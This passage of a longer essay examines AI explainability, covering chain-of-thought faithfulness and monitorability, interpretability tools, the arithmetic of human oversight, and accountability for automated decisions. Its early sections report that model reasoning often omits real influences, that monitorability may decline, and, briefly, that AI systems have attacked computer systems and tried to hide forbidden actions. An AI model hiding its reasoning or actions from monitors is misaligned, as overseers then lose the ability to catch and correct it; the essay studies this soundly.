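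Most users read only a model's answer, which reveals less than its reasoning. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a model gave the wrong answer that a hint suggested. A program searched the reasoning and the answers for telltale words such as "professor" or "leaked". These words appeared only in the reasoning in 55.4 per cent of cases, in both in 32.4 per cent, and in neither in 11.8 per cent. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B produced 819 such answers without a single telltale word, although 93 per cent of its reasoning texts contained one. If a bank used this model to assess applicants and sent them its answers as reasons, the letters could leave out the deciding factor even when the bank's logs contained it.

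The exact percentages are uncertain. Some of the 10,506 answers may be mistakes that the models would have made without a hint. Words such as "pattern" and "source" can appear by chance in thousands of words of reasoning, and a text may mention the professor but attribute the answer to something else. This may be why the word search found mentions of the professor in almost every relevant case, while language models judging the texts found an acknowledgement in only about half. Young reports that the choice of method alone can shift the measured rate by up to 30 percentage points. The finding that reasoning often omits a real influence is more certain than any particular rate.

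Other studies suggest that some of the reasoning contributes little to the answer. Boppana and colleagues examined models' internal activity and found that models often reach an answer early, then keep generating reasoning as if they had not. They named this "reasoning theater".

Even so, written reasoning can be useful without being complete. If a software agent's plan to delete the wrong files appears in its reasoning, an engineer watching the agent can stop it, whatever else the text leaves out. Researchers call this monitorability and distinguish it from faithfulness. It is a weaker requirement and suits a supervisor better than a person affected by a decision, who needs to know which factors counted against her, not just that the reasoning showed no warning signs.

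Monitorability is likely to decline. Pachocki (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, reports OpenAI's research on two indirect measures of it: how well models solve problems without writing out their reasoning, and how far they can control what they write. Better base models and some architecture changes improve the first ability. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful outputs, and training on text written by other models can both increase the second. The measures are imperfect, but they indicate that reasoning will become harder to monitor as models grow more capable. Anthropic has seen the same tendency. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning.

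### Reading internal activity

If the text a model writes is unreliable, researchers may do better to examine the network itself. Interpretability researchers initially hoped to break a network into understandable parts and describe how they work together. The obvious parts are neurons, but many seemed to respond to several unrelated things. One in an image network responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual theory was that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by overlapping them. Researchers therefore trained additional networks to separate the concepts, which meant studying an approximation of the original network.

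Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this theory was largely a mistake, and attributes much of the confusion to badly designed early networks and poor tools. In 2023 an automated project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7 per cent of a language model's neurons, by its most generous measure. For a recent model, Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90 per cent of neurons have one main job, counting the positive and negative side of each separately, and that only 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. These numbers depend on what counts as one job, and Cammarata calls the whole account a working hypothesis. Even if it is right, a list of what each neuron does would not explain a decision to refuse an applicant, because someone would still have to work out how thousands of neurons combined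 to produce it.

The largest research teams have lowered their ambitions. In December 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had turned from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to solving practical problems (Smith, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*). Lindsey described a similar change at Anthropic a year later. A full account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, and the Anthropic team now favours work that could improve safety within about 18 months. The change is partly due to urgency, because AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to hide forbidden actions, and investigators want to know why.

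*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a promising tool for translating a model's activations into English. Activations are the long lists of numbers that a model's units produce as it processes text. One copy of the model describes such a list in a few paragraphs, and a second copy tries to reconstruct the numbers from the description alone. Training rewards the first copy when the reconstruction is close. Anthropic explains in its summary of the work that nobody can check a description directly, because nobody knows what the numbers encode, so the accuracy of the reconstruction serves as a substitute. On a scale where 0 means guessing the average and 1 means perfect recovery, the trained pairs scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

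This procedure doesn't guarantee that the descriptions are true. Two copies of a model could in principle develop a private code that only looked like English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore tested whether the descriptions corresponded to causes of the model's output. They had Claude Opus 4.6 complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Before the second line began, the description of the model's activity already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, converted both versions back into numbers, and added the difference to the model's activity. In about half the trials the couplet no longer ended in "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. So the description corresponded, though only roughly, to something that influenced the rhyme.

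The tool has also helped to find a real fault. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to messages in English. The tool's descriptions repeatedly suggested that the user's first language was Russian, which led the team to faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the replies. Ordinary testing would have revealed the odd replies but not their source. In at least this case, an explanation led engineers to what they needed to fix, although Buijsman suspected that the hope of precise repairs was partly wishful thinking.

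The descriptions are least reliable in their details. If a text mentions a dynasty, the description may name a king who does not appear in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the general theme is usually right and that claims which recur across neighbouring words are more likely to be true, so they look for repeated themes and confirm them by other means. An engineer can work this way, but the refused applicant can't, because she needs the kind of detail that the tool tends to invent, such as which late payment counted against her.

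According to Lindsey, Anthropic already monitors models in everyday use with tools that turn their internal activity into text, but the team does not consider these tools reliable enough to be the main safeguard. A monitor can be useful even if many of its descriptions are partly wrong, because investigators can check what it flags before anyone acts on it. A bank that copied such a description into a refusal letter would skip that check.

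## Whether explanations help the people who supervise a system

Many rules for autonomous systems rely on a human overseer to check outputs carefully. Explanations should help the overseer with appropriate reliance, which means accepting outputs that are right and rejecting those that are wrong. Experimenters can test whether explanations do this because they know which outputs in the experiment are wrong.

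### The arithmetic of oversight

The earlier formula for the accuracy of supervised decisions also shows when supervision is worth having. Let p now be the system's accuracy, a the share of its right outputs that the overseer accepts, and r the share of its wrong ones that she rejects. For yes-or-no decisions, the share of correct final decisions is

pa + (1 − p)r.

If a system is right 90 per cent of the time, an overseer who accepts 95 per cent of its correct outputs and rejects 20 per cent of its wrong ones lowers the share of correct decisions to 87.5 per cent. An overseer who accepts 97 per cent of the correct outputs and rejects half of the wrong ones raises that share to 92.3 per cent.

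Oversight improves on the system when pa + (1 − p)r is greater than p, which simplifies to

(1 − p)r > p(1 − a).

A supervisor improves on the system only if she overrules it rightly in more cases than she overrules it wrongly, so more than half of her interventions must be right. This gets harder as systems get better, because there are fewer mistakes for her to catch and more correct outputs that she might wrongly overrule.

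| Accuracy of the system | Share of wrong outputs she must catch if she overrules 5% of right ones | Share she must catch if she overrules 1% of right ones |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 4% |
| 90% | 45% | 9% |
| 95% | 95% | 19% |
| 99% | impossible | 99% |

The formula treats all mistakes as equally bad. If sending a sick patient home is far worse than ordering a needless test, a doctor who is right only a third of the time she intervenes may still do more good than harm. Conversely, average gains from working with an AI can hide rare but severe failures, as AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* points out. When there are more than two options, an overseer who rejects a wrong answer may also replace it with another wrong one.

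An explanation can change both a and r. Suppose it makes the overseer more willing to accept any output, so that she accepts ten percentage points more of the right outputs and ten points more of the wrong ones. If the system is right 90 per cent of the time, she gains nine points of accuracy on the right outputs and loses one on the wrong ones. Her accuracy rises by eight points, although she is no better at telling right outputs from wrong ones. This kind of deference can at most make her as accurate as the system, and at that point her review adds nothing. An experiment therefore does not show that explanations improve oversight if it reports only that people decided better with them.

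In MIT Sloan Management Review's *AI Explainability*, written with the Boston Consulting Group, an international panel of experts debated whether human oversight can replace explainability. The formula suggests part of an answer. An overseer who has only the output to judge by is as likely to accept a wrong output as a right one, and if the system is usually right, most of her interventions will be mistakes. She needs some way to spot errors, such as an explanation, her own knowledge of the case, or a document that the system never received.

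### What recent studies found

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse experiments in which people worked with generative AI. By October 2026 the agents had extracted 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. People with an AI did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations on average. Only 171 of the comparisons also measured how the AI did alone, and in these, people with an AI did worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone, by 0.35 standard deviations. The same researchers had found a shortfall of 0.23 in an earlier analysis of 370 comparisons, mostly with older kinds of AI. But *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that they found no overall effect in the studies from 2022 and 2023.

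In the experiments Vaccaro and colleagues analysed, people working with an AI improved more on people working alone when the AI's output came with explanations. The paper does not report that explanations helped the human-AI teams outperform the better of the two partners, and it warns that the analysis is exploratory because experiments with explanations may have differed in other ways. The association could also arise because people defer more to an AI that gives explanations. The gains over people alone were also larger when the AI was the stronger partner, and in those cases agreeing with it more often improves the results.

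Experiments can check whether people defer to a system by measuring their responses to right and wrong advice separately. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people received advice from a system that combined several kinds of data, either as one recommendation or broken down by kind of data. Explanations in ordinary language raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points for the single recommendation and 3.8 points for the broken-down advice. When the advice was wrong, people overrode it in 40.0 per cent of cases without explanations and 37.7 per cent with them. That difference could easily be chance, so the improvement did not come from catching more mistakes.

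Explanations by language models may even make people worse at telling correct predictions from wrong ones. In an experiment reported in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people followed an AI's predictions more often when they came with such explanations. Much of the increase came from wrong predictions, and people's decisions were no more or less accurate overall. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) reports a similar result from a large preregistered experiment. Explanations alone made people rely more on a model's answers, both correct and incorrect. People relied less on wrong answers when the model cited sources or when its explanation contained a noticeable inconsistency.

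Some results are positive. Genc, Ahsen and Zhang (2025), in *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension of radiology*, asked 4,302 people without medical training to classify radiology reports as normal or abnormal. Some worked alone, some saw an AI's prediction, and some saw the prediction with an explanation. Explanations improved performance. However, these participants knew little about radiology, so they had much to gain from deferring to a good model.

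Explanations have mixed effects on clinicians, who bring expert knowledge to the decision. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review, covers 13 studies that measured how explanations affected performance. Five found an improvement, six found no effect, and two found that clinicians did worse with explanations than with the same kind of help without them. Buijsman counts Nagendran and colleagues' 2023 study of prescribing among those that found little or no benefit. In a few of the reviewed studies, clinicians trusted the AI less after it had explained wrong advice. Explanations should have this effect, but a hospital can't assume that they will.

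### Ignoring good advice and accepting bad

Earlier experiments show in more detail how supervision fails. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer and colleagues (2023) asked 199 people to decide whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Each person judged a review alone, then saw the AI's verdict and could change their answer. About half also saw an explanation made with LIME, which highlighted the words that had counted most for or against the review. Participants earned a fixed payment plus 12 cents for each correct answer.

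Recording participants' initial answers makes it possible to distinguish people who followed the AI from people who already agreed with it. When participants were initially wrong and the AI was right, they switched to the AI's answer 29.6 per cent of the time without explanations and 38.9 per cent with them. When participants were initially right and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer 71.9 per cent of the time without explanations and 69.5 per cent with them, which is not a significant difference. The explanations led people to accept correct advice more often, with no clear increase in how often they accepted wrong advice.

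This is one of the better results for a standard explanation method, but it is weak. The increase was only just statistically significant, and final accuracy was 56.3 per cent with explanations and 53.9 per cent without, a difference that could be due to chance. People are barely better than guessing at spotting fake reviews, and someone who cannot recognise one will have trouble judging whether the highlighted words are a good reason to call it fake.

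The program in the experiment was 86 per cent accurate in general, but the researchers chose the 16 reviews so that it was right on eight and wrong on eight. Anyone who always followed it would have scored 50 per cent, so the participants were right to be wary of it, although they had no way of knowing that. Buijsman misreads the experiment by citing it as a case of people ignoring a much more accurate system.

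Simply telling people how accurate a system is may help them more than highlighting words. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) separates the loss from accepting advice too often or too seldom overall from the loss from failing to distinguish the cases in which to accept it. Its analysis of another experiment on fake hotel reviews, by Lai and Tan, found that people who knew the model's accuracy distinguished such cases better than people who saw heatmaps of influential words. The two groups were about equally far from the right overall level of reliance. But people adjust only crudely to stated accuracy. In a 2019 experiment by Yin and colleagues that Buijsman describes, people agreed with a model 81 per cent of the time when told it was 95 per cent accurate, and still 75 per cent of the time when told it was 60 per cent accurate.

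Over-reliance can grow as a system improves. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Fabrizio Dell'Acqua had 181 professional recruiters evaluate 44 job candidates with help from an AI. According to Buijsman, recruiters whose AI was 85 per cent accurate spent less time on the task, clicked less and did worse than those whose AI was 75 per cent accurate. Experience helped recruiters who had the weaker AI but was associated with worse performance among those who had the better one. *AI and ethics*, from the English chartered accountants' institute ICAEW, quotes Dell'Acqua's finding that recruiters with low-quality AI "learned to interact better" with it.

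Invented numbers show how this can happen. If the weaker AI keeps a recruiter alert, so that she accepts 95 per cent of its right outputs and rejects 60 per cent of its wrong ones, about 86 per cent of her decisions are correct. If she relaxes with the better AI, accepting 97 per cent of its right outputs but rejecting only 10 per cent of its wrong ones, about 84 per cent are correct. Dell'Acqua concluded that an employer who wants the best combined performance may have to trade off the AI's quality against its effect on human effort. But it would be strange for a hospital to buy worse software deliberately. If people stop checking once a system is good enough, it may be better to divide the cases between the system and people, as the health insurer in the earlier example did.

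### Explanations that make checking cheaper

Attention takes effort, and overseers may be sensible to limit how much they give. The most encouraging experiments on explanation build on this idea. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against what they would gain by getting it right. In many earlier studies, reading the explanation took about as much work as doing the task, so people had little reason to read it.

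They tested this with mazes in five studies with 731 participants. Each maze had four possible exits, and a simulated AI chose the correct one 80 per cent of the time, about as often as people did in pilot tests. The explanation was a coloured line from the start to the exit the AI had chosen. When the AI was wrong, the line went through a wall.

In 10-by-10 mazes, showing the route as a line made no difference to how often people accepted wrong answers, since they could easily solve the maze themselves. It made no clear difference in 25-by-25 mazes. In 50-by-50 mazes, which were hard to solve unaided, people who saw the line accepted fewer wrong answers and made more correct decisions. Written directions ("left, up, right, up") gave the same route but did not help, because they were tedious to follow. When the line turned blue after crossing a wall, none of the 15 people in that group accepted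 a wrong answer. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when they earned 50 cents for a correct answer than when they earned one cent.

So an explanation can reduce over-reliance, which is not simply a fixed flaw in human reasoning. But the coloured line is close to a proof, and few explanations of a decision are. Anyone who sees the line pass through a wall knows that the answer has not been established, even if they know nothing about mazes or the AI. A loan officer who reads that an applicant's short job history raised her refusal score has no such obvious error to check for. The officer sees that the factor is relevant, as it nearly always is, but learns little about whether this applicant would repay.

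*Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (de Jong et al., 2025) reports two experiments on whether explanations help people reject wrong suggestions. In one, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network of points. In the other, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. All of them received suggested solutions with a full explanation, a partial one meant to make them think for themselves, or none. People accepted fewer wrong suggestions with partial explanations than with none, and fewest with full explanations. A limitation of both experiments is that people could check the solution directly once someone had pointed to the relevant part.

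The idea of making people think came from Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*. They found that explanations had done little to reduce over-reliance, and tried "cognitive forcing" instead, for example by having people wait before they saw the AI's advice. People then accepted less wrong advice, but Vasconcelos and colleagues note that they also accepted less right advice. In the formula's terms, r rose and a fell, and with a system that is usually right, a small fall in a can cancel a large rise in r. Cognitive forcing also does not always make people less likely to accept wrong advice. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three versions of cognitive forcing failed to reduce the influence of AI recommendations on judgements of psychiatric patients' risk of violence.

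How a system helps people may matter most after they have grown used to it. *The efficiency-accountability tradeoff in AI integration* (Spatola, 2024) compared a chatbot that gave people instructions for solving puzzles, one that gave only answers, and one that gave both. People who received only answers came to rely on the chatbot more. When its answers got worse, they still relied on it just as much, and those who had relied on it most did worst. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) adds that this reliance made people miss even obvious errors, and argues that time pressure and productivity targets in public offices would have a similar effect. Explanations may therefore be useful even while a system performs well, because they keep overseers in practice for when it fails. A short experiment with a system of constant accuracy would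 miss this benefit.

For a bank, the closest equivalent to the coloured line is probably evidence. If the system reports that it counted a missed payment in March, and the screen shows that month's bank statement, the officer can see in seconds whether the payment is there. This would catch a false record but not a bad inference from a true one. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that people who used an AI's explanations in their decisions tended to report relying on the AI more, while people who used the underlying evidence tended to report relying on the AI less. This is only a correlation, and people who were already wary of the AI may have been more likely to look at the evidence.

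### Explanations that overseers would rather not see

Most of these experiments showed people the explanation without their having to ask. At work, an overseer often has to ask for it, and she may prefer not to. Alex Chan, an economist at Harvard Business School, studied this in *Preference for Explanations* (2025), described in the HBS AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*. Participants acted as loan officers for a private American lender and decided which of two unemployed borrowers should receive a real, interest-free loan of $10,000. An AI had rated one borrower a low risk and the other a high risk. About 80 per cent of participants chose to see the ratings, but only about 45 per cent chose to see an explanation when one was available.

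Participants who earned a bonus if the loan was repaid were keener to see the AI's prediction than participants whose pay did not depend on repayment. They were also more likely to avoid the explanation, especially if they had heard that it might involve race and gender. In a version that drew attention to fairness audits, they skipped the explanation about ten percentage points more often than the other group. When Chan replaced the demographic details with arbitrary ones, the gap almost disappeared, so the participants with the bonus were not just avoiding extra reading.

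According to the paper's abstract, which the blog post *When people rely on A.I. to avoid ethical challenges* (2026) reproduces, participants who learned that the AI had penalised non-white or female borrowers were more likely to overrule its recommendation, even though following it would have maximised profit. An experiment that scores only accuracy would not count this effect of the explanation as an improvement, because by the lender's measure a recommendation that predicts repayment is right. Explanations may therefore help overseers partly by exposing criteria that they refuse to apply, however well those criteria predict.

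A second experiment concerned accuracy alone. An AI rated a loan as high risk, possibly because the borrower had been out of work for two years. Participants said how much they would pay to learn whether this employment gap was the reason. They were then told, for free, that the borrower had spent the two years earning a professional certificate. The amount they would pay fell by 25.6 per cent, even though the explanation should have become more valuable, since they now had grounds to distrust the rating if the gap had caused it. The amount rose only when Chan guided them through the reasoning, in which case it increased by 23.7 per cent.

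The result is discouraging because a human overseer has the most to offer in this situation. She knows something about the borrower that the system doesn't, and she could learn from an explanation whether it matters. If people don't see this, they won't use a button marked "explain". A bank could display the explanation by default and avoid tying loan officers' pay to repayment, but a bank that profits from the pattern has little reason to do either.

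### Useless explanations or missing understanding

One interpretation of the evidence is that explanations do not help overseers, except when they let them quickly check the answer. Buijsman prefers the interpretation that present methods fail to produce understanding. Someone who understands a system should be able to predict what it will do with a new input, but in studies that tested this, people who had seen explanations predicted no better than people who had not. On this view, we can learn little from the experiments about what understanding would achieve, just as we could learn little about a drug from a trial in which the patients never absorbed it.

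The comparison is fair, but if every failure counted as proof that people had not really understood, no evidence could count against explainability. Understanding therefore has to be measured separately from the decisions it is supposed to improve. Researchers could take a system whose explanations are certainly faithful, such as a points formula for loans, and train overseers until they could predict its outputs on new applications. They could then mix in applications that the formula gets wrong. If trained overseers caught no more of these errors than untrained ones did, and overruled just as many correct outputs, the failure would be hard to blame on a lack of understanding. If overseers who understood the formula better caught more errors, Buijsman would have good evidence for his view.

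The trained overseers might well fail. A loan officer who knows the scoring formula can predict every score, but she can't tell from the formula which low-scoring applicants would repay. She also needs to know something the formula leaves out and recognize that it matters. People in the maze experiments, by contrast, caught the AI's mistakes without learning how it searched for an exit. The explanations helped them by exposing bad answers, not by helping them understand the system. The experiments therefore support Buijsman's reading less than he suggests when he cites them.

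Lack of practice is another possible cause of the poor results. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-analysed the 74 studies in the review by Vaccaro and colleagues. A typical study had one session of about 30 tasks, and only ten studies gave participants feedback on which answers had been correct. When people had explanations but no feedback, human and AI together did 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone, but they did 0.30 better when people had both. Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. These results are consistent with people learning from experience which explanations accompany wrong answers.

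The favourable figure rests on 24 comparisons, and the range of plausible values includes zero. None of the studies assigned feedback at random, so those that gave it may have differed in other respects. An experiment could settle this by randomly giving people who use the same system explanations, feedback, both or neither. It should also show people the prediction before the explanation, as *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) does, so researchers can tell which of the two changed a decision. If people with both did no better than people with feedback alone, the case for explaining outputs to overseers would be much weaker.

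Even a positive result would apply poorly to some jobs. A radiologist may learn within weeks whether a biopsy found cancer, but a loan officer may wait years to learn whether the people she accepted repaid. She gets no such feedback on her refusals, which are the decisions applicants care about.

A regulator who has to decide before these experiments are done could require deployers to measure how well their overseers perform. A bank can mix applications containing known errors, such as debts that belong to another customer, with real ones and count how many errors the officers catch. With a hundred planted errors, the bank could estimate r to within about ten percentage points. The bank also needs to know how often officers overrule sound outputs, which it can estimate by having a second officer independently review a sample of their interventions. If explanations help officers catch more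 errors without causing more false alarms, the bank has a reason to provide them whichever general theory of explanation is correct.

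## Accountability and how much explanation it needs

A rule that makes banks count how many planted errors their loan officers catch does little unless someone can demand the results and act on them. The definition of accountability given earlier, from the Dutch scholar Mark Bovens, includes this condition. It requires an actor to explain and justify its conduct to a forum that can question it, judge it and impose consequences. The forum may be a court, a regulator, a parliament or an employer, and sometimes it is the person the actor has harmed.

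Accountability requires a duty to give reasons to people who can question and penalise the decision-maker. *Explanation < Justification* (Gillis and Simons, 2019) describes a king who moderates his decisions because he fears a rebellion. His subjects have some power over him, but he is not accountable to them because he has no duty to give them his reasons. A bank that publishes its program's error rates is transparent, but it isn't accountable to readers who can neither question nor penalise it.

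The actor has to be a person or an organisation. *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance* (Lechterman, 2021) reports that some philosophers would call an AI system itself accountable, since people can sanction it by modifying or deleting it. But deleting a loan program compensates nobody, and the program has no duty to justify anything. Any text it produces about its own output is at most evidence for the forum to weigh. The bank has to account for its own conduct in buying the program, choosing the data, setting the threshold and leaving refusals unreviewed. Bovens's definition leaves open whether the bank must also be able to explain why the network refused a particular applicant.

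People who disagree about accountability are often thinking of accountability to different groups. Lechterman cites research finding that the World Bank is closely accountable to the governments that authorise it but hardly at all to the people its decisions affect, so its defenders and critics can both be right. *From transparency to accountability of intelligent systems* (Williams, Cloete and colleagues, 2022) suggests asking who is accountable, to whom, for what, by which standards, for what purpose and through what mechanism. The answers determine how much transparency or explainability a system needs.

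### Why opacity might make accountability impossible

Coeckelbergh (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability*, bases the demand for explainability on answerability, the duty to give reasons to someone who rightly asks "why?" The argument begins with Aristotle's view that people are responsible for an action only if they control it and know what they are doing:

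1. Only people can be responsible for what an AI system does, because the system has neither free will nor awareness.
2. To act responsibly, people must know what they are doing, which includes knowing the instrument they are using.
3. They must also be able to give reasons to those whom their action affects.
4. A judge or banker who follows a recommendation that she cannot explain fails on both counts.
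5. People who develop or use AI therefore need systems transparent enough to let them answer those affected.

Because of the third step, the banker owes the applicant an answer even if she has excellent evidence that the program is reliable. This duty also covers more cases than Vredenburgh's argument from self-advocacy, because it doesn't depend on what the other person could do with the reasons. Molly's family can't contest the collision or plan around it, but the company that ran the car must still answer to them, just as Coeckelbergh thinks an airline must answer to the families of passengers who die in a crash.

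Coeckelbergh wants people, not machines, to do the explaining, and asks only that a system be transparent enough for them to do so. Developers should find out what the people affected want to know, but nobody should expect more of developers than of anyone else who has to give reasons. Coeckelbergh is stricter about systems, such as some military ones, that act too fast for anyone to reason about what they do, and asks whether society should allow so much automation there.

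The fourth step is the doubtful one. A banker who can't trace how the network used a late payment may still be able to say why the bank uses the program, how well it predicts repayment and who can overrule it. Whether that answers the applicant depends on what she meant by "why?"

One of Coeckelbergh's own examples, the Boeing 737 MAX, involves a different kind of ignorance. Pilots did not know why the aircraft kept pushing its nose down. The software responsible followed a fixed rule and was reacting to a faulty sensor, so Boeing's engineers could have explained its behavior in a sentence. Before the first crash, however, Boeing had left the software out of the pilots' manuals. The pilots needed Boeing to tell them about it, which required no new methods for explaining machines.

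Buijsman also makes the more practical argument that nobody can correct an error without knowing its cause. According to Williams and colleagues, the hope behind many AI principles is that people will find out what went wrong and who must answer for it, and then make a repeat less likely. A forum that accepts "we don't know why it happened" can't tell whether the fault is still there.

A bank can correct some of its lending program's errors without finding their cause. It can reverse a mistaken refusal after rechecking the applicant's income, and it can withdraw the program if its error rate rises. It needs to find the cause only to repair the program, and that cause may be a mislabelled batch of data or a skipped test. The argument for requiring explanations is strongest for systems that people can't easily withdraw. A hospital that depends on a diagnostic program may have to keep using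 it while engineers look for a fault, and patients then have good reason to ask whether the engineers know what to look for.

### Accounting for design choices

The opposing case begins with the decision to use the system. Kroll (2018), in *The fallacy of inscrutability*, argues that no system is wholly inscrutable, because people built it for a purpose and someone judged it good enough for that purpose. Whoever made that judgement can explain it, even if they can't explain an output. If they had no grounds for it, Kroll calls this "malpractice".

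An organisation can account for a system by documenting the choices it made and verifying that the system does what those choices require. A reviewer would ask who set the requirements, which alternatives they considered, why they rejected them, and how anyone knows the finished system meets the requirements. In fields such as aviation, engineers present this material as an assurance case, a document meant to convince a sceptical expert that the system works as intended.

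An assurance case for the car that hit Molly might include the claim that it stops for pedestrians in daylight at up to 50 kilometres an hour, along with the test results and assumptions behind that claim. Investigators would ask what was wrong with the evidence if the collision happened under those conditions, or who let the car drive in the dark if it happened at night. They could pursue either question without knowing how the network interpreted the scene.

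Documents describe what the designers intended, so Kroll also recommends audits, which examine a system's inputs, outputs and effects. The news organisation ProPublica audited COMPAS, a program that predicts rearrest, and found that it wrongly rated black arrestees as high-risk nearly twice as often as white ones. Kroll notes that this disparity follows mathematically from the two groups' different arrest rates and the requirement that a given score mean the same risk for everyone.

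Suppose, for example, that a program flags people as likely to be rearrested. It assesses two groups of 1,000 people, and the police later rearrest 500 in the first group and 300 in the second. In each group, the program flags 70 per cent of those who are rearrested, and 70 per cent of the people it flags are rearrested, so a flag means the same in both. In the first group it flags 500 people, 150 of them wrongly, which is 30 per cent of the 500 who were not rearrested. In the second it flags 300 people, 90 of them wrongly, which is 13 per cent of the 700 who were not rearrested. The disparity comes from a choice about what scores should mean. A list of the factors behind one defendant's score would not reveal that choice, but the people who made it can defend it or change it.

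Kroll's argument is weaker when nobody can fully specify what a system should do. He says reviewers should reject a credit model that learns to judge borrowers by the quality of their clothes. But reviewers first have to discover that the model relies on clothes, and for that they may need the explanation methods he treats as secondary. General-purpose models are even harder to specify, because their developers can't list all the tasks people will give them.

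The actor being held accountable also writes the records. Kroll admits that people who need to review a system usually can't access its design documents, and that poorly documented development is "remarkably common". He adds that even good audit data won't produce accountability if the authorities don't act on them.

### Answering to a public body

Gillis and Simons agree that institutions should account for their choices, and argue that they should do so mainly to regulators and other public bodies. Their example is a driver who wakes up paralysed after a crash and asks why it happened. An investigator's report describes the forces that loosened a wheel and the molecules that broke on impact. The report may be true, but giving it to the driver would evade the question, because the driver wants Ford to justify how the wheel came off a car that it had serviced a month earlier.

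They think explaining a model to the people it affects is often a similar evasion. Suppose Facebook let users change their stated sex, location or interests and see how their news feed changed. Users might learn why they see certain posts and conclude that Facebook had explained itself, although it had not said why it ranks posts by engagement. The most powerful companies have reason to welcome a debate about interpretable models, because it draws attention away from what they use the models for.

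Regulators should instead ask the company to justify the goals of the whole procedure, the outcome it trained the model to predict, the source and labelling of the data, the features it included or left out, and how people and the program work together. Gillis and Simons mention a public-sector project whose developers cut a model from 18,000 features to 200, then 20, then 8, because they wanted to see how it worked. How far to simplify a model is therefore another choice that regulators can ask an institution to justify.

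They prefer regulators because individuals often struggle to understand even simple disclosures, and may not recognise a violation of their rights or act on it. But the loan program has several possible forums, and they need different things from the bank:

| Forum | Its question | What could answer it | Must someone explain a single output? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Why does the bank predict repayment from these data? | Design records and test results | No |
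| Court hearing a discrimination claim | Does the program treat similar applicants from two districts alike? | A comparison of outcomes, and reasons for the criteria | Only if the comparison leaves the cause in doubt |
| Applicant | Was my refusal a mistake? | The data about her, with the deciding factors or a new decision by an officer | Yes, unless an officer decides afresh and gives reasons |

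Gillis and Simons give too little weight to the last row. If the applicant's late payment fell in a week when she was in hospital, as in the earlier example, the bank may still have justified to the regulator its use of payment records, and no statistical audit will pick out her case. Only she knows about the hospital stay, so she has to learn that the late payment mattered, and somebody has to hear her.

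Regulators also need oversight. Gillis and Simons concede that many accountable institutions, such as central banks, are not democratic, and they quote a warning that such bodies can hide abuses behind "veils of legitimacy". Their proposal requires regulators with money, technical staff and the power to punish, and many countries still lack such regulators.

### Explanations that mislead the forum

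A false explanation can harm accountability more than no explanation. In *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"* (2023), Babic and Cohen imagine a prisoner who asks why a judge refused her parole. The judge's clerk looks through the morning's cases and notices that everyone who got parole had earned a high-school equivalency diploma in prison. The prisoner had not, so the clerk tells her that this was the reason. The pattern is real, but the clerk doesn't know whether the judge considered diplomas at all. Campaigners might then spend months attacking a criterion that the judge never used.

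Babic and Cohen argue that methods such as LIME and SHAP work like the clerk, because they fit a simple account to an output after the fact. In their example, an imaginary law school uses a network to assess applicants on an admissions test and college grades. For applicants with a test score of 175, a straight-line approximation of the network puts the required grade average at 3.0, when the actual cutoff is about 3.4. A rejected student who trusted the explanation would aim too low. Two rejected students might also receive contradictory explanations, because the software fits a new line for each.

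The comparison is somewhat unfair to LIME. The clerk sees only that morning's decisions, whereas LIME runs the network on many altered applications, as if the clerk could ask the judge to rule on hundreds of hypothetical prisoners. A pattern LIME finds is therefore less likely to be pure coincidence, though the tests described earlier show that its explanation can still be wrong.

Their objection matters most when an explanation closes a case. They would rather have institutions use an interpretable model, and openly accept any loss of accuracy, than present a doubtful account as the real reason. In the parole case, they would prefer the clerk to admit that nobody knows why the judge decided as she did, but say that the decision is defensible on several grounds. That admission would give the forum a true account to judge. The forum might reply that people should not lose their liberty for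 reasons nobody knows, and the institution would then have to defend its use of the system, as it should.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt program shows that a system can be explainable without being accountable. Between 2015 and 2019, the government used it to recover supposed overpayments from people who had received welfare benefits. The program took a person's yearly income from tax records and compared the fortnightly average with the income she had reported at the time. If she had reported less and could not prove she was right, the government treated the difference in benefits as a debt.

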